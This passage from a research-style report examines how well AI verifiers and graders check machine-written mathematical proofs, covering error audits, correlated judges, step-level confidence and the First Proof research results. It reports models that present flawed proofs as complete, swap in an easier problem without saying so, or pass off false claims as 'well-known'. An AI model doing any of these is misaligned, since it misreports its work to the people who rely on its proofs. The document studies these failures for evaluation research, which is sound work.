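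On these six problems, the 16 checks correctly separated the proofs that got full marks from those that did not. The system accepted proofs for Problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and none for Problems 3 and 6. It submitted its best attempts at those two anyway, so a reader would have needed the internal verdicts to know which submissions to distrust. The team let the search continue after the deadline, and it found a better solution to Problem 6 after more than eight hours. The panel did not accept that one either, and independent mathematicians gave it four points out of seven.

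### An audit of 300 proofs

Six problems are too few to measure error rates, so Nvidia's team also tested the checkpoints on 300 proofs from a run on 30 other problems. The set contained the 25 proofs that the panel of RL and SFT had accepted and 275 that it had not. The outside jury graded all of them, and a proof counted as correct only if it received all seven points. The published rates imply that 123 were correct and 177 were not.

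The false accept rate is the share of incorrect proofs that a panel passes, and the false reject rate is the share of correct proofs that it rejects.

| Panel | Perfect scores required | Correct proofs accepted | Incorrect proofs accepted | False accept rate | False reject rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 8 of 8 | 95 | 56 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| RL | 8 of 8 | 44 | 22 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| SFT | 8 of 8 | 38 | 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
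| GA and SFT | 16 of 16 | 30 | 6 | 3.4% | 75.6% |
| RL and SFT (used at the IMO) | 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| GA, RL and SFT | 24 of 24 | 21 | 2 | 1.1% | 82.9% |
| RL and SFT | 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| RL and SFT | 12 of 16 | 85 | 45 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The panel used at the IMO rejected four out of five correct proofs. A panel this strict suits a search, because accepting a wrong proof ends work on the problem with that proof, while rejecting a correct one only prolongs the search. It is much less suitable for a mathematician who has a single proof to check.

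Unanimity made a large difference. Of the 55 proofs with one or two dissenting scores (14 or 15 perfect scores), 27 were correct. Oddly, proofs with 12 or 13 perfect scores did better, with 35 of 50 correct. These groups are small and the team did not choose the proofs at random, so the exact shares mean little.

The jury gave one of the two wrongly accepted proofs six points, with a deduction for a minor formality. It gave the other zero, because that proof assumed a symmetry between columns that doesn't exist, and a counterexample refutes the optimum it claims to prove. Each of the three checkpoints had scored each proof eight times and given it a perfect score every time, so no voting rule based on those 24 scores per proof could have rejected either one.

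### Whether the checkpoints' errors were independent

If RL and SFT made independent errors, the share of incorrect proofs that passed both would be the product of their false accept rates:

$$0.124 \times 0.045 \approx 0.0056$$

If RL and SFT made errors independently, about 0.56% of the 177 incorrect proofs, or one proof, would pass both. Two did, or 1.1%. This is twice the predicted rate but only one extra proof, and independent errors would produce two or more about 26% of the time. The 95% intervals are also wide, at 4.7% to 20.4% for RL, 0.6% to 9.0% for SFT and 0% to 2.7% for the two together. The audit therefore can't show whether RL and SFT pass the same incorrect proofs much more often than chance would predict.

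There is better evidence that GA and SFT make correlated errors. If their errors were independent, about 2.5 incorrect proofs would have passed both, but six did. The probability of six or more passing by chance is below 2%, but the result is less certain than this suggests because several proofs of the same problem may share a flaw. Pairing SFT with RL was more useful than pairing it with GA, because RL rejected six of the eight incorrect proofs that SFT accepted, while GA rejected only two.

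Outside mathematics, the correlation can be much stronger. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. If *n* judges have an average correlation *ρ* between their errors, they carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones.

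GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so the three provided only as much information as about 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models. Combining leading models with weaker ones produced more independent information, but the majority vote was less accurate than that of the three leading models (91.5% against 93.3%). These figures come from preference judgments, and the correlation may well be different for proofs.

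### Why more checks stop helping

Suppose that a share *b* of incorrect proofs contain a flaw that a verifier never notices, and that each check catches any other incorrect proof with probability *c*. The share of incorrect proofs that pass *k* checks is

$$b + (1-b)(1-c)^k$$

As *k* grows, the second term approaches zero but *b* stays the same. More checks also make the verifier more likely to fault a correct proof at least once. The table uses invented values: the verifier never detects the flaw in 5% of incorrect proofs, and each check has a 50% chance of detecting the flaw in any other incorrect proof and a 2% chance of wrongly faulting a correct one.

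| Number of checks | Incorrect proofs that pass all | Correct proofs that pass all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 98.0% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 90.4% |
| 16 | 5.0% | 72.4% |
| 64 | 5.0% | 27.4% |

Here the first few checks help a lot, but going from 16 to 64 checks removes most of the correct proofs and almost none of the incorrect ones. Only a verifier that misses different errors can lower the 5%.

Real verifiers show a similar limit. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, found that averaging more judgments helped models pick the best proof, but the benefit leveled off at about 32 judgments per proof. They also had GPT-5 judge 48 incorrect proofs for the two hardest problems they considered from the 2025 USAMO, and it accepted seven. Neither taking a majority of five judgments nor giving GPT-5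 a correct solution fixed this. A weaker model, GPT-OSS, had written the proofs, so the failure was not caused by a model judging its own work.

The same pattern appears in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026), which ran three ordinary verification methods three times each on 21 research-level proofs. The methods repeatedly accepted some of the same invalid proofs and rejected some of the same valid ones.

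### What an accepted proof is worth

The probability that an accepted proof is correct also depends on the base rate of correct proofs. Let *π* be the base rate, *t* the share of correct proofs that a panel accepts and *f* its false accept rate. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{accepted}) = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The panel of RL and SFT accepts 18.7% of correct proofs and 1.1% of incorrect ones. GA alone accepts 77.2% and 31.6%.

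| Base rate | Chance that a proof accepted by RL and SFT is correct | Chance that a proof accepted by GA is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88% | 51% |
| 5% | 47% | 11% |
| 1% | 15% | 2% |

Acceptance by the strict panel multiplies the odds that a proof is correct by about 17, compared with only 2.4 for acceptance by GA. At a base rate of 5%, even a proof with 16 perfect scores out of 16 is slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Such base rates are realistic for research problems. On TCSAlgBench, for example, a panel of model verifiers accepted only 5.8% of the proofs that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote in a single pass. At the extreme, none of GPT-5's 48 proofs was correct, so every acceptance was a mistake.

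Rejection by the strict panel only slightly lowers the probability that a proof is correct. If 30% of proofs are correct, a proof that the panel rejects still has a 26% chance of being correct.

These probabilities are rough. If the panel's false accept rate were 2.7%, the top of its interval, the 88% would fall to 75% and the 47% to 27%. The audit set also contained unusually many difficult, high-scoring proofs, and Nvidia's team warns against applying the audit's rates to all the proofs a search produces. The IMO run suggests that typical incorrect proofs are easier to reject. With a false accept rate of 1.1%, the panel would be expected to accept about four of the 384 first-round proofs for Problem 3 if all were wrong, but it accepted none.

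The jury's labels could bias the result the other way. If the jury and the panel both missed the same flaw, the audit counted a false accept as a correct one. One such mistake among the 23 acceptances counted as correct would raise the number of false accepts from two to three. Human graders would have to read the accepted proofs to rule this out.

### Model graders compared with experts

On ordinary contest proofs, the best model graders of 2025 were about as good as people. *The Open Proof Corpus* tested models as graders on 292 proofs, 36% of which were correct. A single reading by GPT-5 matched the human label for 89.3% of the proofs, and a majority vote over five readings matched it for 90.8%. Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs they both graded.

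That last figure measures agreement, not accuracy. If two judges agree 90.4% of the time and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 5% of the time, so even a perfect grader would match only about 95% of the labels. By the same reasoning, GPT-5's majority verdict is also wrong about 5% of the time. But if GPT-5's mistakes had been independent from one reading to the next, the majority of five readings should have matched nearly 95% of the labels. The majority's match rate was only 1.5 percentage points higher than a single reading's, which suggests that GPT-5 kept making the same mistakes.

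High agreement doesn't prove that a grader follows the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule that calls a proof incorrect if the problem contains the word "triangle", correct if the proof contains a row of three hyphens, and incorrect otherwise. It was right on 65.1% of the same test set, compared with 61.4% for GPT-4.1. The rule worked because the models usually failed at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, used hyphens to separate sections.

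A grader's instructions also affect how reliable its verdicts are. Mahdavi and colleagues had a small Qwen model grade each proof in a harder set of contest proofs five times, then took the majority vote. Few of the proofs were correct. With a general prompt, only 18% of the proofs the model accepted were correct. The strict prompt from Huang and Yang's pipeline raised this to 58%, but it also increased the share of correct proofs the model rejected from almost none to 13%.

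In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were also each least accurate when judging proofs they had written themselves. o3's accuracy was 76.9% on its own proofs and at least 84.8% on those of each other model. This is another reason to include a model that didn't write the proof in a panel.

Assigning partial credit is harder than giving a yes-or-no verdict. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) took correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and inserted errors designed to cost a certain number of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. Agreement was measured with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large differences more heavily. Kappa between the two experts was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, or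 exceeded 0.53 without them. The lower figure is more relevant to new mathematics, where no reference solution exists.

When the models had the reference material, taking the most common of 16 grades improved agreement by only about 5% on average. This is a weak test of repeated checking, because the models ran at a setting that makes repeated outputs very similar. Having the model argue for each possible grade and then judge the arguments worked better with the same material, raising Gemini 3 Pro's agreement from 0.45 to 0.63.

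More favorable results often come from easier comparisons. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a model judge agreed with experts on more than 90% of 100 computer science proofs, but that judge had a reference proof. IMO-ProofBench's automatic grader also has one, and its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.93 to 0.96 across 14 public models. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the correlation fell to 0.87 across 170 of the developers' internal models. Such correlations show that the grader can rank models, but the grader could still misjudge many individual proofs.

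Dang and colleagues tested the same grader on 1,000 solutions that experts had already graded, counting six or seven points as a pass. The grader passed 31.7% of the solutions that experts had failed and failed 6.2% of those that experts had passed. Their own grader, which had no reference solution, was much stricter. It put only 28.1% of solutions in the same grade band as the experts, compared with 59.4% for the first grader. It passed just 17.2% of the solutions that experts had failed, but it also failed 26.1% of those that experts had passed. A pass from the stricter grader therefore multiplies the odds that a solution deserves to pass by 4.3, compared with 3.0 for a pass from the first grader.

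## Confidence in single steps

A model's confidence in each step of a proof would show readers where an error is most likely. A mathematician who knows only that a 40-page proof is 60% likely to be correct has to read all 40 pages, but could start with Lemma 7 if they knew that most of the doubt concerned it. Confidence levels for the steps also seem to give a probability that the whole proof is correct, since the proof holds only if its steps do.

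### Multiplying the steps

If a proof has *n* steps and each is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability that all of them are correct is *p* to the power *n*. For fifty steps,

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^{50} \approx 0.08$$

A small change in confidence per step greatly changes confidence in the whole proof. To be 90% sure of all fifty steps of a proof, a reader would need to be about 99.8% sure of each.

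The steps of a real proof are not independent. Suppose ten steps all rest on one lemma that has a 90% chance of being true, and nothing else in them is in doubt. Multiplying the ten steps' probabilities gives 35%, but the steps are either all correct or all wrong, so the right figure is 90%. If fifty steps each have a 99% chance of being correct and the relation between their errors is unknown, the chance that the whole proof is correct could be anywhere from 50% (if no two errors ever occur together) to 99% (if they always do).

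A better procedure is to judge each step on the assumption that everything before it is correct. Doubt about a lemma then counts only once, so the product of these conditional probabilities is exactly the probability that no written step contains an error. This is not quite the probability that the proof works.

Some errors are easy to repair. Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdvancedMathBench*, had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs and found that minor slips often came before the real failure. The experts therefore separated fatal errors, which invalidate the argument, from recoverable ones such as a slip in notation. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a prompt, under which a checker should report a gap if the proof depends on the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods.

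A missing case can invalidate a proof even if every written step is true. In one solution to a 2024 IMO shortlist problem, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a number as an integer *m* plus a remainder *β* and argued by cases. Pandit and colleagues report that human annotators noticed the solution never covered even *m* with *β* between 0 and 1/3, and marked the step containing the case analysis as wrong. An open model used as a verifier accepted that step.

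### Divisible by 6 and by 4

The following proof is meant to show that *n*³ − *n* is divisible by 24 for every odd *n*. The theorem is true, but the proof is wrong. The confidence values are invented.

| Step | Confidence that the claim is true | Confidence that it follows from what came before |
|---|---|---|
| 1. *n*³ − *n* = (*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1) | 99% | 99% |
| 2. Three consecutive integers include an even number and a multiple of 3, so 6 divides the product | 99% | 99% |
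| 3. As *n* is odd, *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are both even, so 4 divides the product | 99% | 99% |
| 4. Since 6 × 4 = 24, 24 divides the product | 98% | 1% |

Multiplying the confidences that the claims are true gives 95%, while multiplying the confidences that they follow gives 1%, and only the second figure measures confidence in the proof. Step 4 assumes that a number divisible by 6 and by 4 must be divisible by 24, but 12 is a counterexample. A judge who knows the theorem, or tries it with *n* = 3, 5 and 7, will find every line true and may miss the error.

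The separate figures for each step also show how little of the proof needs fixing. Since *n* − 1 and *n* + 1 are consecutive even numbers, one of them is a multiple of 4, so their product is divisible by 8. It is also divisible by 3, and since 8 and 3 have no common factor, it is divisible by 24. A reader told only that the proof had a 1% chance of being correct might have thrown it away.

### Verifiers that look for the first wrong step

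The oldest of the current methods trains a separate model, called a process reward model, to score steps. The model takes a problem and a partial solution and returns a score for the latest step, and a threshold turns the score into a verdict. Pandit and colleagues trace these models to work by Hunter Lightman and colleagues in 2023. Other researchers then replaced human labels with automatic ones, for instance by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reached the right answer. Pandit and colleagues object that such scores measure whether a step could lead to a correct final answer, not whether the step is correct. Step 4 above would score very highly on that measure.

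In the Hard2Verify benchmark, process reward models and general-purpose models must name the first wrong step in each solution or report that there is none. A model's score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, and it gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the exact step. The table compares this score with the score for deciding only whether a solution contains an error.

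| Verifier | Is there an error? | First wrong step, asked directly | First wrong step, after labeling every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| o3 | 82.6 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B (process reward model) | 64.9 | 37.3 | not tested |

Every verifier was much better at detecting that there was an error than at locating it. The Qwen process reward model had scored 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test of the same skill with easier problems, most of which had a single answer, but it scored less than half that on Hard2Verify. Longer reasoning helped the general-purpose models label steps, but majority voting over up to 16 quick judgments from a small model barely helped.

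Kong and colleagues' July 2026 benchmark uses newer models and university mathematics, up to the level of doctoral qualifying exams. They also checked whether a verifier that rejected a flawed proof had given the right reason. A model compared each explanation with the experts' notes, and its judgments matched those of human assessors 96.7% of the time.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason |
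|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

In about a quarter of the cases where GPT-5.5 correctly rejected a proof, its explanation was wrong or incomplete, so someone using it to repair the proof could easily have worked on the wrong passage. Nearly 90% of the flawed proofs it accepted had reasoning errors or structural ones, such as an incomplete argument. Kong and colleagues suggest that many of these failures can be seen only by examining the argument as a whole. GPT-5.5 also rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict about things like conventional omissions. The benchmark is weighted toward proofs on which repeated checks had disagreed, so these rates are probably worse than they would be for ordinary proofs.

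People also disagree about where a proof goes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) had experts annotate solutions to science questions. In a trial with 18 solutions, pairs of annotators agreed 85.9% of the time on whether there was an error but only 43.4% of the time on the exact step, or 64.3% if neighbouring steps counted as agreement. That study looks for the earliest false claim, while *FaithSieve* (2026), which uses formal verification to help locate errors, looks for the earliest step that makes a proof unreliable. If a proof has a harmless error on line 2 and a fatal gap on line 9, the first definition can pick line 2 and the second line 9.

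### Token probabilities at each step

The model's token probabilities provide a score for each step without a second reading of the proof. A common measure is entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many possible next tokens. Each step's score is the average or maximum entropy over its tokens, and the highest-scoring steps are treated as suspect.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a step's maximum entropy helps locate the first error in flawed answers to mathematics questions by three open models. The 10% of steps with the highest maximum entropy included the first wrong step in 14% to 23% of the answers, compared with about 10% for steps picked at random.

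One example explains the poor result, because in it a model gave a wrong word a much higher probability than a harmless one. While keeping track of players who swap positions, the model put one of them at "left" midfielder instead of "right", having given "left" a probability of 77%. Later it began a sentence with "At", to which it had given a probability of only 25%, because "After" and "Now" would have served equally well.

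Wen and colleagues instead slightly disturb the numerical representation of all the preceding text and measure how much each token's probability changes. The probability of "At" hardly changed, while that of "left" fell to 70% and that of "right" rose from 22% to 30%. When they chose the disturbance to make the whole answer less likely, the most sensitive tenth of the steps contained the first error in 34% to 45% of flawed answers. This is a clear improvement, but the method still misses the first error in more than half of flawed answers and requires access to the model's internals.

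Other results on entropy conflict. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports higher average entropy in invalid stretches of reasoning, with a rise where the failure begins. But *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) found that entropy fell at similar rates in correct and incorrect solutions to AIME problems. Both can be true if errors raise entropy on average but not by enough to identify a particular bad step. Similarly, Ma and colleagues found that the average token probability over an entire solution predicted correctness better than the probabilities of the answer tokens, because the average added up many small differences.

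Later steps may be harder to assess. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth. But the study had no labels for individual steps, so it compared the probabilities with whether the final answer was right. None of these experiments used research-level proofs.

### Keeping only claims whose premises survive

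*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) uses the dependencies between steps instead of scoring each step in isolation. GPT-4 splits an answer into claims, and GPT-4o draws a graph of which claims rely on which. Each claim gets a risk score based on how rarely it appears in five alternative answers to the same question. The method then removes every claim whose risk is above a threshold, along with every claim that depends on a removed one.

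The threshold comes from a statistical technique called conformal prediction. People label the claims in *n* earlier answers, and the method chooses a threshold from the risk levels at which errors begin to appear in them. If the new problem is drawn from the same source as the earlier ones, and *α* is the error rate the user will tolerate, then

$$P(\text{every remaining claim is correct and supported}) \ge 1-\alpha$$

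On competition problems with final answers, Rubin-Toles and colleagues reached 90% while keeping close to 80% of the claims. They needed the graph because a filter that judged each claim separately could delete a true claim and keep the next one, which relied on it.

The guarantee is an average over many answers and does not apply to any single proof. It also wouldn't extend from competition questions to an open conjecture. A proof with a claim removed is usually no longer a proof. If the filter deleted step 4 of the divisibility argument, the three remaining statements would be correct but would not prove the theorem. Even among the filtered competition answers without errors, only 64% still contained the correct final answer at the 90% setting.

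The filtered answers can still be a useful starting point. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave GPT the filtered answers from that setting and asked it to fill in the gaps, its error rate was 11%, compared with 28% when it started from nothing. A weakness of the method is that GPT-4o struggled to draw the graph for long answers containing many claims. In *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026) extend the approach to science questions and note that the true dependencies may not be available in practice. Working out which steps depend on which is a large part of checking a long proof.

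### Rewriting a proof into separate modules

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to rewrite a proof as modules, so that its dependencies are explicit. Each module contains its premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion, all in ordinary mathematical language. The same model then checks each module in a separate call, assuming that the results the module cites are correct. Another call compares the complaints from these checks with a chosen standard of strictness and produces a verdict or a list of errors. The whole process can run several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

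This would turn step 4 above into a module with the premises "6 divides *m*" and "4 divides *m*" and the conclusion "24 divides *m*". The counterexample 12 is easy to find when the rest of the argument is hidden. Barkallah and colleagues give a real example from a solution to Problem 6 of the 2024 IMO. An early result showed that a set *S* cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of *S* have the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the early result. The module put the two statements side by side, and the checker detected the change.

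Modules could also help a checker find missing cases. If each case has its own module, another module has to show that the cases together imply the theorem, and the checker can look there for a case that was left out.

On Hard2Verify, this modular method and an ordinary step-by-step check each found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs with GPT-5.4 mini, but the modular method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. Checking each original step in isolation, without the rewriting, worked less well. Errors were much harder to find in real papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers containing 109 errors that their authors later corrected, and after eight runs the modular method and the ordinary check each still missed roughly 40% of the errors.

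The most demanding test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project that gives AI systems questions from mathematicians' own research. Referees had found 24 errors in these proofs. With GPT-5.5, one run of the modular method found 66% of them, and 77% of the errors it reported matched one the referees had found. The ordinary check found 54%, and 76% of the errors it reported matched. The modular method found only about three more errors, so its advantage needs to be confirmed on a larger set of proofs.

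If the model silently corrects a flawed argument while translating it, the checker will approve the corrected proof instead of the original. Barkallah and colleagues use an optional pass to compare the two versions and repair discrepancies, but that comparison also relies on a model's judgment. Step-level checking can also be too literal. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, the checker faulted a valid proof for not stating that a certain group was linear, which specialists take for granted.

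### Smuggled premises

A proof can also fail because it presents a false claim as common knowledge and then reasons correctly from it. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, call this premise smuggling. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write eight proofs for three First Proof questions. A manual reading found that every proof depended on at least one unsupported claim.

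One question is whether a certain random field from quantum physics keeps essentially the same probability distribution when it is shifted, and the correct answer is no. Gemini began one of its proofs by stating that the field's distribution is equivalent to a much simpler one, and added, "This is a fundamental result in constructive field theory." The claim is false in three dimensions. The rest of the proof follows correctly from it, so a checker that took each step's premises for granted would object only to the claim that Gemini presented as an established result.

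Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's audit searches a proof for phrases such as "well-known", "standard argument" and "clearly". A second model then reads each matching sentence in context and checks whether it states a substantial claim that the argument needs but that has no proof or citation. The audit flagged five sentences, and all five were real smuggled premises, but they came from only four of the eight proofs. In the other four, the problem appeared without any such phrase, for instance when a proof applied a real theorem in a setting where its conditions fail.

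These figures are very rough. All five flags were correct, but that is compatible with a true precision as low as 48%. The audit caught four of the eight proofs, which is compatible with a detection rate anywhere from 16% to 84%. Only one person made the manual judgments. All eight proofs were flawed, so the test couldn't measure how often the audit would flag a sound proof. The test is mainly useful for showing that checking citations isn't enough, because a smuggled premise may have no citation to check.

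### Whether models flag their own weak steps

No published study appears to have asked a leading model to mark the doubtful steps in its own proofs and then compared those marks with experts' labels. One IMO 2025 prompt invited models to flag uncertain steps, but its authors didn't report which steps the models flagged. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a set of tools for economic theory, similarly instructs models to flag any important claim that is plausible but unproved. It also warns that "a model cannot flag an error it does not perceive".

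The closest test is in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (Theron, 2026). Four open models solved school and competition problems and, after each step, stated their confidence that everything so far was correct. Claude Opus 5.5, given a reference solution, located the first error in each attempt. Theron analysed 2,017 flawed attempts at problems that the models solved only some of the time.

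| Model | Confidence at the first error | Average confidence in error-free solutions | Errors where confidence fell by 10 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 95.5% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.2% | 99.3% | 8.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 99.2% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
| Phi-4 | 99.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

Among steps at the same position in a solution, the models' confidence separated those before the first error from the rest with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.56, which made it almost useless for locating errors. However, these were small models without the long reasoning of current systems, and the problems had final answers, so a leading model might do much better on a proof.

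Theron also replaced the stated confidence at the first error with 10% and let the model continue. Models recovered more often than when the stated confidence was 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. Marking a correct step with 10% made models abandon good reasoning and lowered their success rate by up to 22.8 points.

Models may be able to recognise more of their errors than they flag while writing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* found that incorrect proofs often failed at trivial steps. In one proof, a model inferred *B* from "*A* or *B*", an error one would expect it to spot easily if shown the step alone.

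## Research-level proofs under expert and machine checking

First Proof tests AI systems on questions that mathematicians have answered in their own research but not yet published. The systems can't look up the answers, and experts read the submissions, so the project gives an unusually clear record of how well claims about research problems hold up under review. But AI systems now write far more proofs than mathematicians can check. Developers increasingly publish Lean proofs as well, but readers still have to work out what the computer has checked.

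### Ten questions in February 2026

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) posed ten questions from fields such as stochastic analysis, symplectic geometry and numerical linear algebra. Each had a proof of roughly five pages or less, which the team kept encrypted until 13 February. They first tried the questions on two public models, Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro, which correctly answered only Questions 9 and 10.

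Question 6 asks whether every network contains a reasonably large set of points whose links to each other are weak compared with the whole network. "Reasonably large" means at least some fixed constant *c* times a given share of the points. Gemini claimed to have proved that such a constant exists, but its argument became very vague near the end. GPT-5.2 Pro said that it could not answer the question, but gave the correct partial result that *c* can't be larger than 1/2.

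In some attempts at Question 2, models solved an easier problem with a well-known solution. The question asks for a single function *W* that works for every representation *π* in a certain class, but in these attempts the model chose a different *W* for each *π*. It acknowledged the change in only some of them.

In the following week, companies and amateurs submitted their own attempts. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, said in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved perhaps eight problems but also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage".

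### Aletheia's abstentions and OpenAI's withdrawal

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent that uses Gemini to write and check proofs. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of it without human help and asked mathematicians to judge the results. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same problems, posted all ten attempts and said which ones it believed were correct. The table shows OpenAI's revised opinion, from *Our First Proof submissions* (2026).

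| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B | OpenAI's opinion of its own attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No solution | No solution | Not endorsed |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | Endorsed, then withdrawn |
| 3 | No solution | No solution | Not endorsed |
| 4 | No solution | No solution | Probably correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question | Probably correct |
| 6 | No solution | No solution | Probably correct |
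| 7 | Fatally flawed | Correct | Not endorsed |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct (5 of 7 experts) | Not endorsed |
| 9 | Correct | Correct | Probably correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct | Probably correct |

Aletheia gave no answer on four problems, either reporting "No solution found" or running out of time. Only the first outcome reflects a judgment about a proof, and Feng and colleagues don't say which outcome each problem had. They consider reliability the main obstacle to using AI in research mathematics, and suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for greater accuracy.

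Aletheia was usually right when it answered. Version A was right on four of its six problems, and version B on five of six if the disputed Problem 8 counts as correct. Feng and colleagues report six out of six, but they reached that figure by choosing the better version for each problem, and they acknowledge using their own expertise to do so.

A final automatic check did little to remove the remaining errors. It rejected one attempt at Problem 3 but passed all three answers that the experts did not accept. In one of these, version A relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The rule fails for some infinite spaces, and some of the public models' attempts at the problem had made the same mistake. The check classified the solution as fixable, and Aletheia revised it, but the fatal flaw remained.

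OpenAI initially endorsed six of its ten attempts. Within a week, it withdrew its endorsement of Problem 2 after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. If the remaining five are right, five of the six endorsed proofs were correct, the same share as for Aletheia B. But OpenAI's endorsements reflected human judgment. Its staff consulted experts, sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and chose the best of several attempts on some problems. The model produced a proof for every problem, so a reader with only its output would have had ten candidates and no way to tell that about half were wrong.

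### Thirty-nine submissions in June 2026

The organisers ran the second batch themselves. Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its solutions with no human help. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, recruited 30 experts to referee the submissions. Two or three experts read each submission without knowing which system had written it. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if it was so easy to fix that the referee would not need to see the correction.

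OpenAI entered ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and three academic teams entered systems that call public models many times. The table includes an admission only where the editors' summaries clearly mention one, so the true numbers may be higher.

| System | Main model | Submitted | Passed | Failed | Failed but admitted a gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | $3,186 |
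| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 1 | 9 | 2 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil got six of the ten problems basically right. It submitted nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers repeatedly failed, as its developers explain in *ProofCouncil* (2026). The organisers think it would probably have solved that problem too, since plain ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) also gives the best score as six or seven, but says the number is uncertain because of verdicts near the pass mark.

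Four of the 22 failed submissions clearly admitted that they were incomplete. Two more, both from Momus, were inconsistent about whether they were complete. One of these said at the start that its solution was only partial, then continued as if it were complete. This is a higher rate than in the 2025 contest proofs, where about one in 15 incorrect solutions included an admission. However, Momus's software inserted disclaimers after technical failures, so some of its admissions may not have come from the model.

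ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's submissions read as finished proofs, but half of them were wrong. The referees' summaries do not mention the model admitting to any of these five failures. OpenAI's prompt had told the model to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". Like the prompt for the 2025 USAMO, it gave the model no approved way to abstain.

### Four answers to one problem

Each system gave a different kind of response to Problem 5, which asks for a proof or disproof that a certain equation has at most one invariant distribution, meaning a pattern of random behaviour that stays the same over time. The equation describes a quantity that spreads along a line like heat while random noise disturbs it and a sharp force acts wherever its value is zero.

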